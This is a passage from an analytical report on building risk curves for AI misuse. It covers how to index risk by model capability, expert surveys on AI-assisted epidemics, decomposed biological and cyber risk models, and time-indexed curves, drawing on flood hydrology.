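To use the curve, an analyst needs a way to measure c. Murray and colleagues rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to develop a certain kind of malware if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Interpolating between the answers gives a probability for any level in between.

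The table compares a benchmark with three other candidates. The ratings are judgements, and the reasons follow.

| Index | Link to harm | Saturation | Resistance to gaming | Comparability across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | Indirect | Often fast | Weak | Good if test conditions match |
| Human uplift trial | Closest, for the tasks tested | Slower | Fairly strong | Poor |
| Composite index | Weak | Slower, if new tests replace easy ones | Fairly strong | Good |
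| Qualitative tier | Close in wording, but without numbers | Only at the top tier | Weak if developers rate their own models | Poor across developers |

Evaluators can easily run benchmarks on every new model. Murray and colleagues require a benchmark on which the best models still score well below the maximum, because once several models get nearly everything right, they all have the same c even if one is much more dangerous. A curve indexed to AISI's Zero Energy range would have needed a new scale within months. Developers can also train models on the tasks, deliberately or not. Murray and colleagues also assume that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, so a model with uneven skills has no clear place on the scale.

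A human uplift trial, such as the one with 153 novices described earlier, is closer to actual misuse, and a developer would find it hard to fake because the participants have to do the work. But trials are expensive, and Murray and colleagues note that the results apply to particular models and quickly go out of date. The results also depend heavily on the task. Scale Labs, an AI evaluation group, and its partners found that novices with AI beat trained experts on several computer-based biology tests. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in the completion of laboratory tasks, although novices with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps. An analyst who indexed the curve to the Scale Labs study would give the same generation of models a much higher c than one who used the laboratory study.

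If a developer trains on one benchmark, a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index changes less than the score on that benchmark. The index also allows comparisons between very different models, but much of what it measures has little to do with killing people. An improvement in mathematics can raise the index as much as an improvement in virology.

Developers often sort models into qualitative tiers that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that defines its critical levels as those where, without mitigation, AI "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The review found no numbers for severity or probability. Indexing a risk curve by such tiers is also partly circular, because an analyst has to judge the risk to assign the tier and then uses the tier to estimate the risk. Righetti avoids this by basing his laboratory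 threshold on the result of an uplift trial. The threshold is met if AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

For biological misuse, an uplift trial is the best of these anchors. Benchmarks can place new models on the risk curve between trials, but only if the trial is repeated often enough to check that a given benchmark score still corresponds to the same amount of practical help.

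### Learning about a capability and causing it

"The risk given capability c" can mean either the risk we should expect after learning that AI has reached c, or the risk that would result if someone brought AI to c and changed nothing else. Statisticians write the second as F(N | do(c)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two can differ a lot, because learning that AI has reached c also gives us evidence about the rest of the world.

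In an invented example, AI progress in general is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a particular model may or may not reach level c.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model reaches c | 80% | 20% |
| Yearly risk of a disaster if it does not | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Yearly risk of a disaster if it does | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The capability adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk in both cases. But an expert who learns that the model has reached c will think there is an 80% chance that progress is fast, and will estimate the risk at 0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.78%. An expert who learns that it has not reached c will put that chance at 20%, and will estimate the risk at 0.2 × 0.8% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.32%. The estimates differ by 0.46 points, more than four times the risk that the capability adds. The other 0.36 points come from what the expert has inferred about other AI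 systems.

This probably happens in real surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028 assuming that AI had achieved certain results by early 2026. Most of them had expected those results between 2030 and 2040. An expert who takes the assumption seriously has to conclude that AI is advancing much faster than expected, which may explain part of the increase in the estimates. Experts could also lower their estimates if they assume that governments would respond to such a dangerous capability.

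The problem remains when the index is a randomized trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters how their estimates of outbreak risk would change if a future trial found more uplift (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Randomization lets researchers measure AI's effect on participants' skills, but forecasters must still judge how those skills would affect outbreak risk. A striking trial result would also be evidence about AI in general. Parry and colleagues therefore describe higher uplift as "associated with" higher risk.

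Some inference is necessary because a single task stands in for a whole set of skills, so Murray and colleagues encourage experts to consider what else a model could do if it solved that task. This inference becomes a problem when experts also change their assumptions about other models, attackers or governments. A survey can limit this by stating s, a and d, as well as the date and which other models exist. Emergency planners may prefer the estimate that includes every inference, since they have to prepare for all the conditions they face, but developers deciding whether to release a model need an estimate of the model's causal effect.

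### Hard cases

If the same model weights run a year later in better software, with more tools and more computing time per task, the risk rises but c, the score at release, stays the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may test a model with weaker tools, fewer attempts or less computing power than later users will have. The solution is to measure the whole system, including its tools and computing budget, and to measure it again when those change. A single number may then still be enough, but it describes the model only in the setup that was tested.

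Two models with equal overall scores are harder to handle if one is good at biology and the other at hacking. Suppose the first would lead to 500 events per million years that kill ten or more people, and 100 that kill 100,000 or more. For the second, the figures are 5,000 and 1. The curves cross, so neither model is more dangerous at every death toll, and no single value of c can produce both. The analyst needs a separate capability score for each kind of harm:

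F(N) = F_bio(N | c_bio, s, a, d) + F_cyber(N | c_cyber, s, a, d)

This sum is valid as long as each event belongs to only one category. It can be too low if skills reinforce each other, and Murray and colleagues note that a capability tolerable alone may become a concern when combined with another. A single score causes less error when comparing general-purpose models, because their skills tend to improve together.

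A developer might also release the weights of a previously closed model. On the day of release, c is the same, but a expands and s weakens. The size of the jump depends on how well the safeguards worked before. In the Scale Labs study, model refusals did not meaningfully limit access to most of the relevant information, so a closed model may already offer less protection than it seems to. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thought that closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders could together remove most of the added risk at a fixed capability. So c can stay a single number if the curve shows s and a separately. After release, though, users may train the model further, which raises c.

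Risk need not rise with c if defenders gain the same capability. Suppose that AI quadruples the number of attacks, but defenders use it to halve the attackers' chance of success at each of three steps. The rate of successful attacks becomes 4 × (1/2)³ = 0.5 times what it was. If defenders take six months to deploy their improvements, the rate is 4 times the original for the first half of the year and 0.5 times the original for the second, an average of 2.25 times over the year. The same capability level can therefore produce two very different risk curves, depending on d.

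Jackson and colleagues describe how a modeller can include defence as a variable in a network of causes. However, a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it needs an extension to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected outbreak risk to rise with novices' skill. This is reasonable for misuse if other conditions are held fixed, but it is not a general law.

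### Capability as a source of risk

The main objection to tying risk curves to a capability level is Jackson and colleagues' point that capability is a source of risk, not risk itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses a standard definition from safety engineering, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Capability is none of these. Ziosi and colleagues list other sources of risk alongside capability, including a model's tendencies, its connections to other systems and the context of its use. They argue that limits based on capability often neglect outside factors such as the threat from attackers. If so, a curve labelled only with a benchmark score could mislead readers into thinking that the score determines the risk.

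The conditional curve answers this objection in principle because it treats capability, c, as one of the conditions on which the risk, F, depends, and the analyst can state the others. But stating a condition is easier than measuring it, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well AI safeguards work as severely limited. The notation also omits detail. Two equally capable models may differ in how often they exceed their instructions, which would require another variable, and d alone stands for the defences of every hospital, company and government that an attacker might target.

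An analyst who reports F(N | c) without the other conditions has not avoided them. The result is an average over all the combinations that might occur:

F(N | c) = Σ F(N | c, s, a, d) × P(s, a, d | c)

Suppose that, at a given capability, events with 1,000 or more deaths would happen once in 10,000 years if the model stayed closed and once in 500 years if its weights were public. With a 25% chance of public release, the average is 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.000575 per year, or about once in 1,700 years. That is nearly six times the closed model's frequency and less than a third of the open model's. The average would change as soon as the developer announced its decision, even though the model's capability stayed the same.

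## Published estimates of risk at given capability levels

The published estimates specify only some of these conditions, so the experts consulted have to imagine the rest. Most of the estimates concern biology or hacking. Some researchers describe an AI capability to experts and ask them to estimate the yearly risk of a disaster. Others estimate the number of attackers, their chance of success and the harm from each attack, and then multiply the three.

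### What biology experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

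Participants gave a baseline estimate and then revised it for thirteen imagined AI capabilities. One was a result on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. These are some of the experts' median answers:

| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
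| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar.

The last two rows hold capability fixed, which very few published estimates do. The safeguards and screening would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the capability adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

The second and third rows are harder to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus is surely a greater practical achievement than doing well on a test, yet its median risk estimate is slightly lower. The gap is small, and a median from 46 people is imprecise. Some respondents may also have thought that AI with expert knowledge would help skilled attackers as well as beginners. Still, the answers seem to reflect a general sense that risk would be four or five times higher, more than a precise estimate for each capability.

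All of these numbers are points at N = 100,000, so they can't show whether AI would make epidemics more frequent or more deadly.

Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. The error bars on the institute's chart show the uncertainty of the median, which is much smaller than the spread of answers. A later survey by Parry and colleagues gives an idea of that spread. They asked about accidental and deliberate outbreaks in 2028 that cause 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median was again 0.3%. But a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers covered a factor of 200.

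### What happened when the capability arrived

AI passed the virology test years earlier than most participants had expected. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the virology test.

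TIME's headline said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. This follows if the experts would raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% after learning only that AI had passed the test. In practice, they would also have learned other things by then, such as whether AI was helping beginners in real laboratories.

So far there is no sign that forecasters' estimates have risen fivefold, though the survey by Parry and colleagues is only a rough check. They began work on it in August 2025 or later, when AI had already passed the virology test. If passing the test had raised experts' estimates fivefold, the survey's median should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The respondents were mostly or entirely different people, and some may not have known about the test result, so the survey does not prove that the original group would have stayed at 0.3%.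 The institute told TIME that it planned to ask that group again.

Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16% and 8%. Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory.

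After seeing the trial result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps partly because people had seen each other's forecasts.

The respondents then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models in 2026. Their median estimate of yearly outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. The estimates rise by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of success. They form a kind of risk curve, but not an F-N curve, because they relate risk to capability at a single severity.

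The respondents expected a repeat of the trial to find 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so they regarded the 25% and 50% results as distant. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because the same respondents had overestimated the success rate in the trial, but forecasters had expected the virology test result years later than it came.

### From a laboratory trial to a yearly risk

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, estimates the risk of an epidemic by combining estimates of its components. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning at most five people not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

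Such attackers face three main barriers: finding a virus likely to spread, obtaining materials and working undetected, and having the laboratory skill to make the virus. Righetti's main scenario is that AI lowers the second and third barriers and nobody adds new safeguards. His threshold for laboratory skill is the uplift-trial result described earlier. AI meets the planning threshold if a panel of experts judges that it helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

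He divides the people who might try into three groups. Arrows show what changes when AI meets both thresholds.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

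The model works in four steps:

1. Multiply the size of each group by the share who could make the virus.
2. Remove those whom the authorities would catch or who would fail for other practical reasons.
3. Multiply by the yearly rate of attempts and add up the groups.
4. Multiply by 20%, the chance that an attack takes off into an epidemic.

Righetti enters a range for each uncertain parameter and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the result. The central estimate is 0.15% a year without AI help (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (90% interval 0.15% to 12.75%).

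Most of the increase comes from science graduates. Eleven times as many of them could make the virus and those who could are twice as likely to try, so their contribution to the risk rises 22-fold. The contribution of biology PhDs only doubles. An uplift trial can test the elevenfold increase in ability, but not the assumption that people become twice as likely to attempt mass murder when AI makes it easier. That assumption doubles the contribution of the two largest groups.

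One row of the table, as labelled, implies that the authorities stop biology PhDs twice as often as people with less training, which is odd. If the row is actually the share who are not stopped, the rounded values give a risk of 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it, which is fairly close to the simulation. With the row as labelled, they give 0.17% and 2.4%.

The model also has an estimate of deaths, which makes it possible to compare three levels of capability:

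| AI capability | Expected deaths per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Help with laboratory work and planning | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| The same, plus help with finding a virus | 50,000 | 3,000 to 984,000 |

These intervals are very wide and overlap, but much of the uncertainty comes from factors that affect every row, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. So the sevenfold increase between the first two rows is probably less uncertain than either number.

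Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own values. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. A web abstract of Righetti's report gives these figures as his own conclusion, so both the reviewers' figures and his own are in circulation. Righetti describes his estimate as more of a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI, since it leaves out larger groups and states.

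### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, developed a more general version of this approach. They first choose a scenario, which for hacking combines an attacker, a target and a method. They estimate each factor in the scenario for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then re-estimate the factors at several benchmark levels, as described earlier, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their estimates.

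Here is an invented scenario in which criminals break into small companies and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI at level c |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of locking the company's files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
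| Expected damage per year | $25 million | $130 million |

No single factor more than doubles, but the expected damage is about five times as high. An evaluator who studied each row separately might see nothing alarming, which is a good reason to look at the whole chain.

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. They estimate in two rounds, with a discussion in between to find out why they disagree. The simulation turns their ranges into a distribution for expected yearly damage. In principle, an analyst could then say with 90% confidence that a model scoring above a certain level will lead to more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. Because few people are expert in both AI and a particular kind of harm, Murray and colleagues also experiment with language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

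*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial of the idea, which was small. The researchers gave experts information from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and had them estimate probabilities of harm. The researchers thought the method looked promising but needed improvement. A pilot like this can show that experts are able to answer such questions, but not that their answers are right, because there is very little data on attacks that AI made possible.

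Barrett and colleagues then applied the full method in a companion paper, with nine models of different cyberattacks by attackers ranging from hobbyists to states. They chose Cybench and BountyBench from more than 20 benchmarks. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates.

The link between the benchmarks and the attacks is the weakest part of these models. Some experts objected that the puzzle they were given had little to do with the attack step they had to judge. SaferAI wants to add richer evidence, such as cyber range results, records of what models do during tests, and incident reports. That would help, but it would make the capability index harder to reduce to one number.

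### Letting the steps depend on each other

SaferAI's simulations treat the factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues compare this scenario-based approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event can depend on the events before it.

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of entering a network unnoticed. An unnoticed attacker has an 80% chance of reaching the important computers and then a 90% chance of stealing the data. If the defenders notice the attacker, these chances fall to 10% and 20%. The overall chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 37%. An analyst who treated the last two steps as independent and multiplied their average chances, 45% and 55%, would get 25%. This estimate is too low because the attackers who do well at one step are mostly the same ones who do well at the next.

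A network can also absorb new evidence. Say an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that AI gives beginners real help in the laboratory. A trial would detect this help 60% of the time if it exists, and would report it by mistake 5% of the time if it does not. If the trial finds nothing, the chance that AI gives real help falls to

0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 22%

and every risk estimate that depends on it falls too. An analyst can therefore update the model after a new benchmark result or incident without asking experts to start again.

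These networks need many inputs. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten such causes needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for these networks, and that calculating with large ones is also hard. A modeller can reduce the number of probabilities by assuming that the causes act separately, but this brings back part of the original problem.

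An analyst could combine the two approaches by writing out a scenario as SaferAI does and using a network for the few steps where dependence matters most.

### Asking for the total or for the parts

Risk modellers disagree about whether to break an estimate of the yearly damage from a new AI model into parts, or to show experts everything known about the model and ask them for a single overall estimate.

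Those who favour asking experts directly for a total estimate worry mainly about what a decomposed model leaves out. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, a static model doubles its estimate of the damage. But more profitable attacks attract more attackers, and if the number of attempts also doubles, the damage quadruples. If companies respond to their losses with better security and bring the success rate back down, attackers may lose interest and the damage may not rise at all. Governments could also intervene, the easiest targets could run out, or AI could enable a kind of attack that the model doesn't include. Unlike a model with fixed steps, an expert estimating the total can take all of this into account, at least roughly.

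They also think the comparison with nuclear safety is misleading. Engineers can calculate how pumps and valves interact in a reactor, so they can learn things from a reactor model that they could not have guessed from the parts. Multiplying the number of hackers by their attempts and success rates adds much less information.

The modellers argue that decomposition helps because people find narrow questions easier. Some older research on expert judgement found that estimates built from parts were better than direct estimates of the total, although nobody has shown that this applies to AI. A decomposed model also shows where the risk comes from, which a single estimate of 1% a year does not. If most of the risk comes from the first break-in, companies can concentrate their safeguards there.

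SaferAI's modellers found that experts agree more readily on narrow questions, and count this as an advantage. The critics reply that if experts agree on all the parts of an estimate but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the parts, so the modeller has hidden the disagreement in a structure that most of them would reject. The modellers answer that experts asked about the total may be imagining different scenarios, and narrow questions at least ensure that they are estimating the same thing. Both explanations could be true, and a modeller could find out by asking the same experts for the parts and the total, then having them explain any difference.

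For biology, the two methods give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated a rise from 0.3% to between 1.25% and 1.5% by judging the total, and Righetti calculated a rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. The similarity provides only limited support for the estimates because they cover different events and conditions and are not independent. Righetti drew on survey forecasts and had the institute's help with a survey.

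I don't think the evidence supports the claim that narrow questions are easy. The question in the laboratory trial was about as narrow as they get, and virologists still overestimated AI users' success by a factor of nearly eight. But the trial also exposed the mistake within months.

Researchers can't test a direct estimate of 0.3% a year this way, because even if it is exactly right, the expected wait for the event is more than 300 years. The best argument for decomposition is that researchers can check some of the parts. They can't check the model's structure that way, so SaferAI's plan to calibrate its models with direct estimates makes sense. SaferAI has not done so yet because experts' time is scarce and expensive.

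### Could these estimates give a full curve?

Righetti's model comes closest, because it has both a frequency and a range of death tolls. He estimates 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. As a worked illustration, suppose that this interval describes how much epidemics would differ from one another, and that death tolls follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median toll is then 1 million and the average is about 2.7 million, close to his figure. Multiplying the share of epidemics above each toll by his two frequencies gives two exceedance curves, in events per million years:

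| Deaths, N or more | Share of epidemics | Without AI help | With laboratory and planning help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 1,425 | 9,975 |
| 1 million | 50% | 750 | 5,250 |
| 10 million | 5% | 75 | 525 |
| 100 million | 0.05% | 0.8 | 5 |

The second curve is seven times as high as the first everywhere, because only the frequency changes.

The bottom row depends almost entirely on the choice of distribution. If epidemics above 10 million deaths instead become ten times as rare with each tenfold increase in the toll, the share that kill at least 100 million is 0.5%, and the frequency with AI help is about 52 per million years, ten times the figure in the table. Both distributions fit Righetti's interval equally well, since it stops at 10 million.

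The interval could also mean that epidemics would all be about equally deadly, but Righetti is unsure how deadly. The true curve would then be flat up to some unknown toll and drop to zero beyond it. The table would be an average of many such curves and would not resemble any of them.

Surveys could fill this gap by asking about several death tolls under the same conditions. Combining existing surveys doesn't work nearly as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, covers a much larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a probability of 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These numbers shouldn't be plotted on the same graph as the 0.3% and 1.5% for epidemics, because the epidemic estimates are for a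 single year and include epidemics that don't involve AI, while the catastrophe estimates span several years and include any kind of AI disaster. The conditions also differ, since "rapid" progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is far beyond passing a virology test.

Dependence between the inputs affects both the height of the curve and its uncertainty. Suppose a model multiplies four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, with lognormal errors. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of nine. If one mistaken belief, such as one about how well AI gives practical advice, pushes all four inputs the same way, the product is uncertain by a factor of 81. A regulator who wanted to be 95% sure that the risk was below a limit would need a central estimate one-ninth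 as high in the second case as in the first.

The estimates also don't extend to the highest levels of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute based its condition on the performance of virologists, which AI has already surpassed. SaferAI's method can't distinguish between models that solve every task on its benchmark. Parry and colleagues stopped at 50% success among novices. Extending their line to 100%, the top of the scale, gives a yearly risk of about 2.5%, but AI could keep improving in ways that a trial with novices doesn't measure. For example, in Righetti's model, help with finding a virus more than triples expected deaths even if no additional person learns to do the laboratory work.

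## Risk curves tied to a date

A capability-conditional curve gives the risk if AI reaches a certain level, but not when AI will reach it. A health ministry planning for 2028 needs a time-indexed curve, which gives the risk for a stated calendar period, whatever AI can do by then. Surveys have supplied single points on such curves, like the chance of a deadly epidemic in 2028. The dated curves below are worked illustrations. The most useful ideas for building them come from engineers who design for floods in a changing climate.

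### Three clocks

"The risk from AI in 2028" is ambiguous because it could refer to the calendar date, a model's release date, or the time since its release. The release date largely determines what the model could do at first and which safeguards it came with. As time passes after release, users find jailbreaks, build tools around the model and, if they have the weights, train it further. The calendar date determines how good outside defences are and which other models an attacker could use instead.

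The total hazard at a date t is a sum over every model still in use:

λ(t) = Σ uᵢ(t − rᵢ) × hᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ is the release date of model i, uᵢ is how much people use it at that age, and hᵢ is its hazard per unit of use at date t. The developer of a closed model can bring uᵢ to zero by switching the model off, but nobody can do that for openly released weights, because the copies are on other people's computers. Most ordinary users will move to newer models, but someone planning an attack may prefer an old model without monitoring to a better one with strong safeguards. An old model's hazard per unit of use can also rise as people build tools for it, or fall as defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

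In an invented example, a developer releases the weights of one model a year for three years and then stops. Each model is twice as hazardous as the last, and each model's use halves every year. The table gives each model's contribution to the chance of a disaster, in chances per million.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | | 250 |
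| 3 | 25 | 100 | 400 | 525 |
| 4 (no new model) | 12.5 | 50 | 200 | 262.5 |

The risk for year three is 525 if it covers everything that could go wrong during that calendar year. It is 400 if it covers only the first year of the model released then, and 800 if it covers that model's whole life (400 + 200 + 100 and so on). In year four, half the previous calendar year's risk remains, although the developer releases nothing that year. If all three models had been closed and the developer had switched each one off after a year, the yearly totals would have been 100, 200, 400 and zero.

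The sum counts each disaster once, under the model the attacker used. Withdrawing Model C in year three might not remove the full 400-in-a-million risk counted under it, because some attackers would switch to Model B.

### Averaging over capability levels

Nobody knows which capability level AI will have reached by a future date, so a dated curve has to average over the possibilities. Imagine a large number of possible versions of year t. In a share P(c | t) of them, AI is at level c, and the frequency of events with N or more deaths is the height of the curve for that level. The average over all the versions is

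F(N | t) = Σ P(c | t) × F(N | c, t)

The t in the last factor stands for the safeguards, access and defences expected at that date. The conditional curves should include everything an analyst would infer from learning that AI had reached level c, such as faster progress elsewhere. Using the causal effect of the capability alone would be wrong, because the weights are forecasts about the real world, not about an intervention.

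Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI reaches the higher of two levels, and take the biology experts' figures of 0.3% and 1.5% as the yearly risks at the two levels. The dated risk is then

0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.02%

If AI might reach the higher level partway through the year, the weight should be the expected share of the year during which AI is at that level. If the chance that AI has reached it rises steadily from 40% in January to 60% in December, the average is 50%, which gives a risk of 0.9%.

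The yearly risk will be either 0.3% or 1.5%, depending on which level AI has reached, and the weighted average of 1.02% will be of no use once people know that level. An insurer who has to set a price today can sensibly use the average. A hospital planner would do better to consider the two cases separately, since preparations for a 1.02% risk would be excessive if the risk is 0.3% and inadequate if it is 1.5%.

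An average also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each capability level. If there is a 5% chance of a level at which disasters are 100 times as frequent as at the ordinary level, and a 95% chance of the ordinary level, the dated risk is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 times the risk at the ordinary level, and the unlikely level contributes 84% of it.

Strictly, the formula does not work with expert medians like 0.3% and 1.5%. It holds for the beliefs of one consistent person, and the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Here are three invented experts who have the same medians as the survey and who all accept the 60% chance:

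| | Risk at lower level | Risk at higher level | Dated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.36% |
| Expert B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Expert C | 0.1% | 5% | 3.04% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The experts' median dated risk is 1.5%, but putting the median inputs into the formula gives 1.02%. Means avoid this problem here, because the mean dated risk is 1.63% by either method. But the two methods would give different means if the experts disagreed about the date and those who expected the capability soonest also thought it most dangerous.

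Another problem is that the experts' 0.3% estimate was unconditional, so it already includes some chance that AI reaches the higher level. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk given the capability at 1.5%, can't consistently think the capability is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The experts mostly expected the capability in the 2030s, so their estimate of the risk without it was probably only a little below 0.3%. This introduces a small error into the 1.02% figure, but the error would be large in a survey whose respondents thought the capability was likely.

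### A hazard that quadruples every year

The two-level example has a single jump in it. A hazard that grows continuously is easier to treat as a trajectory. Suppose that the rate of some disaster starts at 0.001 per year and quadruples every year, so λ(t) = 0.001 × 4^t. The cumulative hazard in year k is the integral of λ over that year:

H = 0.001 × (4^k − 4^(k−1)) / ln 4

| Year | Cumulative hazard in the year | If the first rate stayed constant |
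|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0087 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0346 | 0.001 |
| All three | 0.0454 | 0.003 |

The probability of at least one disaster in the three years is 1 − e^(−0.0454), or about 4.4%. If the first rate stayed constant, it would be 0.3%. Year three accounts for 76% of the hazard, so a forecast for the whole period depends mostly on its last year, which the analyst knows least about.

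A trajectory like this has to end eventually. By the end of year ten, the formula would give more than 1,000 disasters a year, far too many for almost any event worth plotting on an exceedance curve. People would respond, or attackers would run out of targets, long before then.

### Errors in the date

An analyst who knows exactly how dangerous each capability level is can still draw a badly wrong dated curve by misjudging when AI will reach each level. On the quadrupling trajectory, the three-year probability is 4.4% if the forecast dates are right, 16.6% if everything happens a year earlier, and 1.1% if everything happens a year later. If the early and late cases are equally likely, their average probability is 8.9%, twice the figure for the central date. Uncertainty about dates therefore raises the dated risk, even when the forecast is as likely to be early as late.

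Forecasts of AI progress can miss by years, as most of the biology experts' forecasts for the virology test did. On a trajectory that quadruples every year, a five-year error in the date puts the curve off by a factor of about 1,000. Forecasters also err in the other direction, as when they overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory.

The curve also depends on which event the date refers to. A capability may first appear inside a company, then in a public product, and then in weights that anyone can download. AISI estimated the gap between closed and open models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If the hazard quadruples yearly, an analyst who confuses the closed-model date with the open-model date will misestimate the hazard by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, even with a perfect forecast of technical progress.

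The two-level average is much less sensitive, staying between 0.3% and 1.5% whatever chance the analyst gives the higher level. That is a good reason to build a dated curve from a few capability levels that experts have assessed rather than by extending a growth rate, although this range holds only while AI stays within those levels.

### How hydrology handled a changing flood hazard

Engineers who build dikes and dams have had to think about this for longer. They traditionally design for a return level, such as the flood that occurs on average once in 100 years, and estimate it from past records by assuming that the probabilities don't change (stationarity). In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in the journal *Science* that "stationarity is dead" because human-caused climate change was altering rainfall and river flow around the world. Hydrologists had long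 allowed for dams and deforestation in a single river basin. Replying to critics in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) explained that climate change was different because it was global and had no precedent to learn from.

One response was to keep the return period and redefine it. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, let the yearly probability of a flood vary. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for successive years, the expected wait for the first flood is

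T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

This reduces to 1/p when all the probabilities equal p, but it can be very different from that stationary answer when the probabilities change.

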